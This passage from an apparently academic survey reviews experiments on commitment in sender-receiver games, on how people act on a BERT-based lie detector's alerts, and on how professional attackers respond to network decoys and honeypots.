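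In a 2019 version of the paper, Fréchette and colleagues report results from 384 students at New York University. Each sender announced a rule for sending messages, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the message. The computer used the announced rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. In half the treatments senders could say anything, and in the rest they could hide the colour but not misstate it. The students played 25 rounds, and the analysis covers the last ten.

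Fréchette and colleagues measure how much the messages reveal by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make. It is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything:

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Lies allowed: predicted | Lies allowed: observed | Lies impossible: predicted | Lies impossible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
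| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The changes go in the predicted directions. Senders also abandoned their announced rules when they could. In sessions where lies were possible and the rule applied 80% of the time, the correlation would have been 0.43 under the announced rules alone, but it was 0.02 with the revised messages. This supports the assumption that an uncommitted sender will abandon a rule that was worth announcing.

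The sizes of the changes fit the theory less well. Under full commitment, the theory predicts that banning lies makes no difference, but messages revealed far more when lies were impossible. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behaved as if their announced rule did not bind them. Without commitment, the best strategy is to say "red" for every ball if lies are possible, and to disclose every red ball if they are not.

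The low correlation under full commitment is partly due to how the measure works. A sender who says "red" for 60% of the blue balls, instead of 50%, leaves a Bayesian receiver with a 45% probability that the ball is red. The receiver then always guesses blue, and the correlation drops to zero, though the messages still carry information. Another measure compares a Bayesian receiver's average belief that the ball is red when it is red and when it is blue. The gap was 30 percentage points instead of the predicted 25, so by this measure the senders revealed slightly more than predicted.

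Receivers understood that an announced rule meant little if it rarely applied. When lies were possible and the rule always applied, their guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with the ball's colour. Most receivers guessed red once the probability of red passed a cutoff, which varied from person to person. A sender who aims to make receivers exactly 50% confident that the ball is red will therefore fail to persuade the more cautious ones, so it would be safer to lie less than is optimal in theory.

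The experiment isolates commitment unusually well, but the computer enforced the rule and told receivers how often it applied. The experiment also had no detector, so it did not test the prediction that a committed sender will lie more to offset better detection.

### How people use a lie detector

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, give the closest test of how receivers respond to alerts. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. After removing unsuitable answers, they used 1,536 statements to train a detector on BERT, an early language model from Google.

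The detector flagged 81% of lies and 47% of true statements, so β = 0.81 and α = 0.47. Its overall accuracy was 67%. Current language models may be more accurate, but a detector with many false positives is useful for testing whether people treat alerts with suitable caution.

Another 2,040 people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether to call it a lie. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer and knew that half of all the statements were false. An accusation could cost the author the £2 bonus. von Schenk and colleagues randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions:

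- **Baseline:** the judges had no detector.
- **Forced:** every judge saw the detector's prediction.
- **Choice:** judges could buy the prediction for £0.05.
- **Blocked:** judges could ask to buy it, but then learned that it was unavailable and got their money back.

The judges' accusation rates and the accuracy of their accusations imply how often they accused liars and honest authors:

| Condition | All authors accused | Liars accused | Honest authors accused | Correct decisions |
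|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Forced | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Choice | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| Blocked | 23% | 22% | 25% | 48% |
| Detector alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Without the detector, judges accused far fewer people than were lying, and were no better than chance at picking the liars. Showing everyone the detector's prediction more than doubled the share of liars accused and barely changed the share of honest authors accused. Even so, judges would have been right more often if they had always followed the prediction.

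With half of the statements false, Bayes' rule implies that a lie is 63% likely after a "lie" prediction and 27% likely after a "truth" prediction. A judge who wants only the £0.50 should therefore follow the detector. In the Forced condition, judges made an accusation after 40% of "lie" predictions and 13% of "truth" predictions. Judges who bought a prediction in the Choice condition followed it much more closely, making an accusation after 85% of "lie" predictions and 6% of "truth" predictions.

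The judges may have had good reasons to be reluctant to accuse. After a "lie" prediction, accusing the author raised a judge's expected earnings by only 13 pence and put £2 of the author's money at risk, so a judge who cared a little about the author could reasonably refuse. The judges also had to assess the detector's reliability for themselves, whereas the receiver in the model knows α and β.

About 31% of judges in the Choice condition and 32% in the Blocked condition asked for the detector's prediction. They were more likely to ask if they thought the detector was better than the average person or than themselves, or if they thought it made few false accusations. Their estimate of its overall accuracy and their guilt about a wrong accusation had no clear effect. For someone who would otherwise guess, following the prediction was worth about 8 pence and buying it cost 5. The gain was small,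 so declining to buy is only weak evidence of distrust.

The people who asked for a prediction may have already been more inclined to accuse. In the Blocked condition, those who asked accused 28% of authors and the others accused 21%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the two groups did not differ inherently, but the data are also consistent with a modest difference.

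They also suggest that people who would not have asked for a prediction ignore one they are given. The figures fit this fairly well. If 30% of the judges in the Forced condition had behaved like the buyers, and the rest had accused 20% of authors whatever the detector predicted, accusations would have followed 39% of "lie" predictions and 16% of "truth" predictions.

A modeller should therefore distinguish the detector's error rates from those of the person using it. The detector had β = 0.81 and α = 0.47, but the judges who saw its predictions accused liars at a rate of 0.37 and honest authors at a rate of 0.24. If the sender cares only about accusations, the judges' rates determine whether a lie is worth telling.

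### What a prior of one half cannot show

The judges' experiment does not test the prediction about extreme priors. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, the same detector would flag 81 lies and about 424 true statements. A judge who understood this would ignore the alerts, because 84% of them would be false.

People may not adjust that far. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, set out several alternatives to Bayes' rule, including a model by David Grether. With two types, it can be written as:

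posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (factor for the evidence)ᵇ

Under Bayes' rule, the exponent on the prior odds, a, and the exponent on the likelihood ratio, b, both equal 1. If a is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If b is below 1, the person gives the evidence too little weight. An experiment in which both sender types are equally common cannot detect base-rate neglect, because the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

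In the honeypot game, the two biases have opposite effects on when the attacker withdraws. Suppose again that every machine looks active and the attacker's detector has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. After an alert, a Bayesian attacker withdraws if more than 19% of machines are honeypots. This threshold falls to 5% with a = 1/2 and b = 1, and rises to 28% with a = 1 and b = 1/2. An experiment that repeated the same alerts at several priors could show which bias matters more.

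### Alerts that change the sender

Models with detectors usually assume that an alert affects the sender only through the receiver's response. *The lie deflator* describes three studies in which people had a chance to cheat for money, took a mock polygraph test, and then had another chance to cheat. The experimenters told each participant, at random, either that the test had indicated deception or that it had not.

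In the first study, people cheated less after the test whether they had passed or failed. In the second, taking the test without getting a result did not reduce cheating. The third study removed the test's role as a moral reminder, and the results no longer affected how much people cheated. Cheaters who had passed were less physiologically aroused than those who had failed, so a false "pass" may make people more comfortable when they cheat without increasing how much they cheat.

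A random detector should be useless in a signaling game if both players know this. In these studies, the detector's result could still influence later behaviour because participants took it as a judgement of their honesty. The studies had no receiver who used the result to make a decision, so they do not test the equilibrium predictions about detection.

Effects like these are harder to separate in the field. For example, the Vanderbilt staff who gave up after a warning may include both snoopers it deterred and honest staff it inconvenienced.

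### Professional attackers and decoys

Most laboratory participants have never broken into a network, but *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, recruited professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. The study separately varied whether a network contained decoys and whether attackers were told it might.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the participants:

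| | Not told about deception | Told that there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 35 | 28 |
| Decoys | 30 | 30 |

Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. In half of the conditions, the network also had 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. The informed participants read one extra sentence: "There may be deception on the network." (The paper says at one point that everyone with decoys received this sentence, which would contradict its own design.)

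Decoys and the warning together changed the attackers' behaviour the most, compared with the group that had neither. Decoys can therefore work even when attackers suspect them. Earlier research disagreed about whether attackers should know about the deception. One survey concluded that deception works better when they don't, while other work predicted that informed attackers would suspect traps everywhere and mistake ordinary faults for deception.

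One failed break-in suggests that a machine is a decoy but does not prove it, because human error, faulty tools and working defences also make attacks on real machines fail. The warning makes attackers more likely from the start to attribute a failure to a decoy. A signaling game assumes that the attacker's prior matches the true share of decoys. The study is valuable because it changes what attackers believe independently of what is on the network.

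The experiment does not test whether honeypots deter attacks. The participants' job was to attack, and decoys wasted their time but carried no penalty comparable to the loss of 22 in the honeypot game. Decoys made up 50% of every network that had them, so the results cannot show a threshold at which attackers withdraw. A test of the threshold would need to vary the share of decoys, impose a real penalty for attacking one, and let participants leave.

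*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception on the attacked computers themselves. The deception prevented participants from completing a task that involved stealing data, and made them more confused and surprised. This supports the basic idea that false information can stop an attacker, but not any particular prediction about how often a defender should provide it.

In *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, Reeves and Ashenden studied how attackers plan a route. They showed ten offensive-security professionals a map of a simulated network with 972 nodes, such as users, computers and access groups. Each participant explained how they would reach the administrators' group, then learned that some nodes were decoys and planned again. One said they might "give up and find a softer target".

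The second routes were longer, but the defender did not need more decoys to detect them. The algorithm that placed the decoys assumes that attackers always take a shortest path, but it still worked here when informed attackers took longer routes.

This evidence is thin because only six participants gave a usable route both before and after the announcement. Four could not name a specific path once they knew about the decoys, so excluding them may hide the strongest reactions. The study also had no control group that planned twice without hearing about decoys, and people might choose a longer route the second time anyway. No decoys were in place during the sessions, so the study tests how an announcement affects plans, not what attackers would do after their first failed attempt.

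Attackers may also dislike risk more than a model's payoffs reflect. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* found that people generally preferred more certain outcomes when a defender disguised machines. In the honeypot game, an attacker who treated the loss of 22 as 33 would withdraw once honeypots made up 31% of the network, instead of 41%. A defender who relied on this and kept honeypots at 31% would not deter an attacker who lacked that extra caution.
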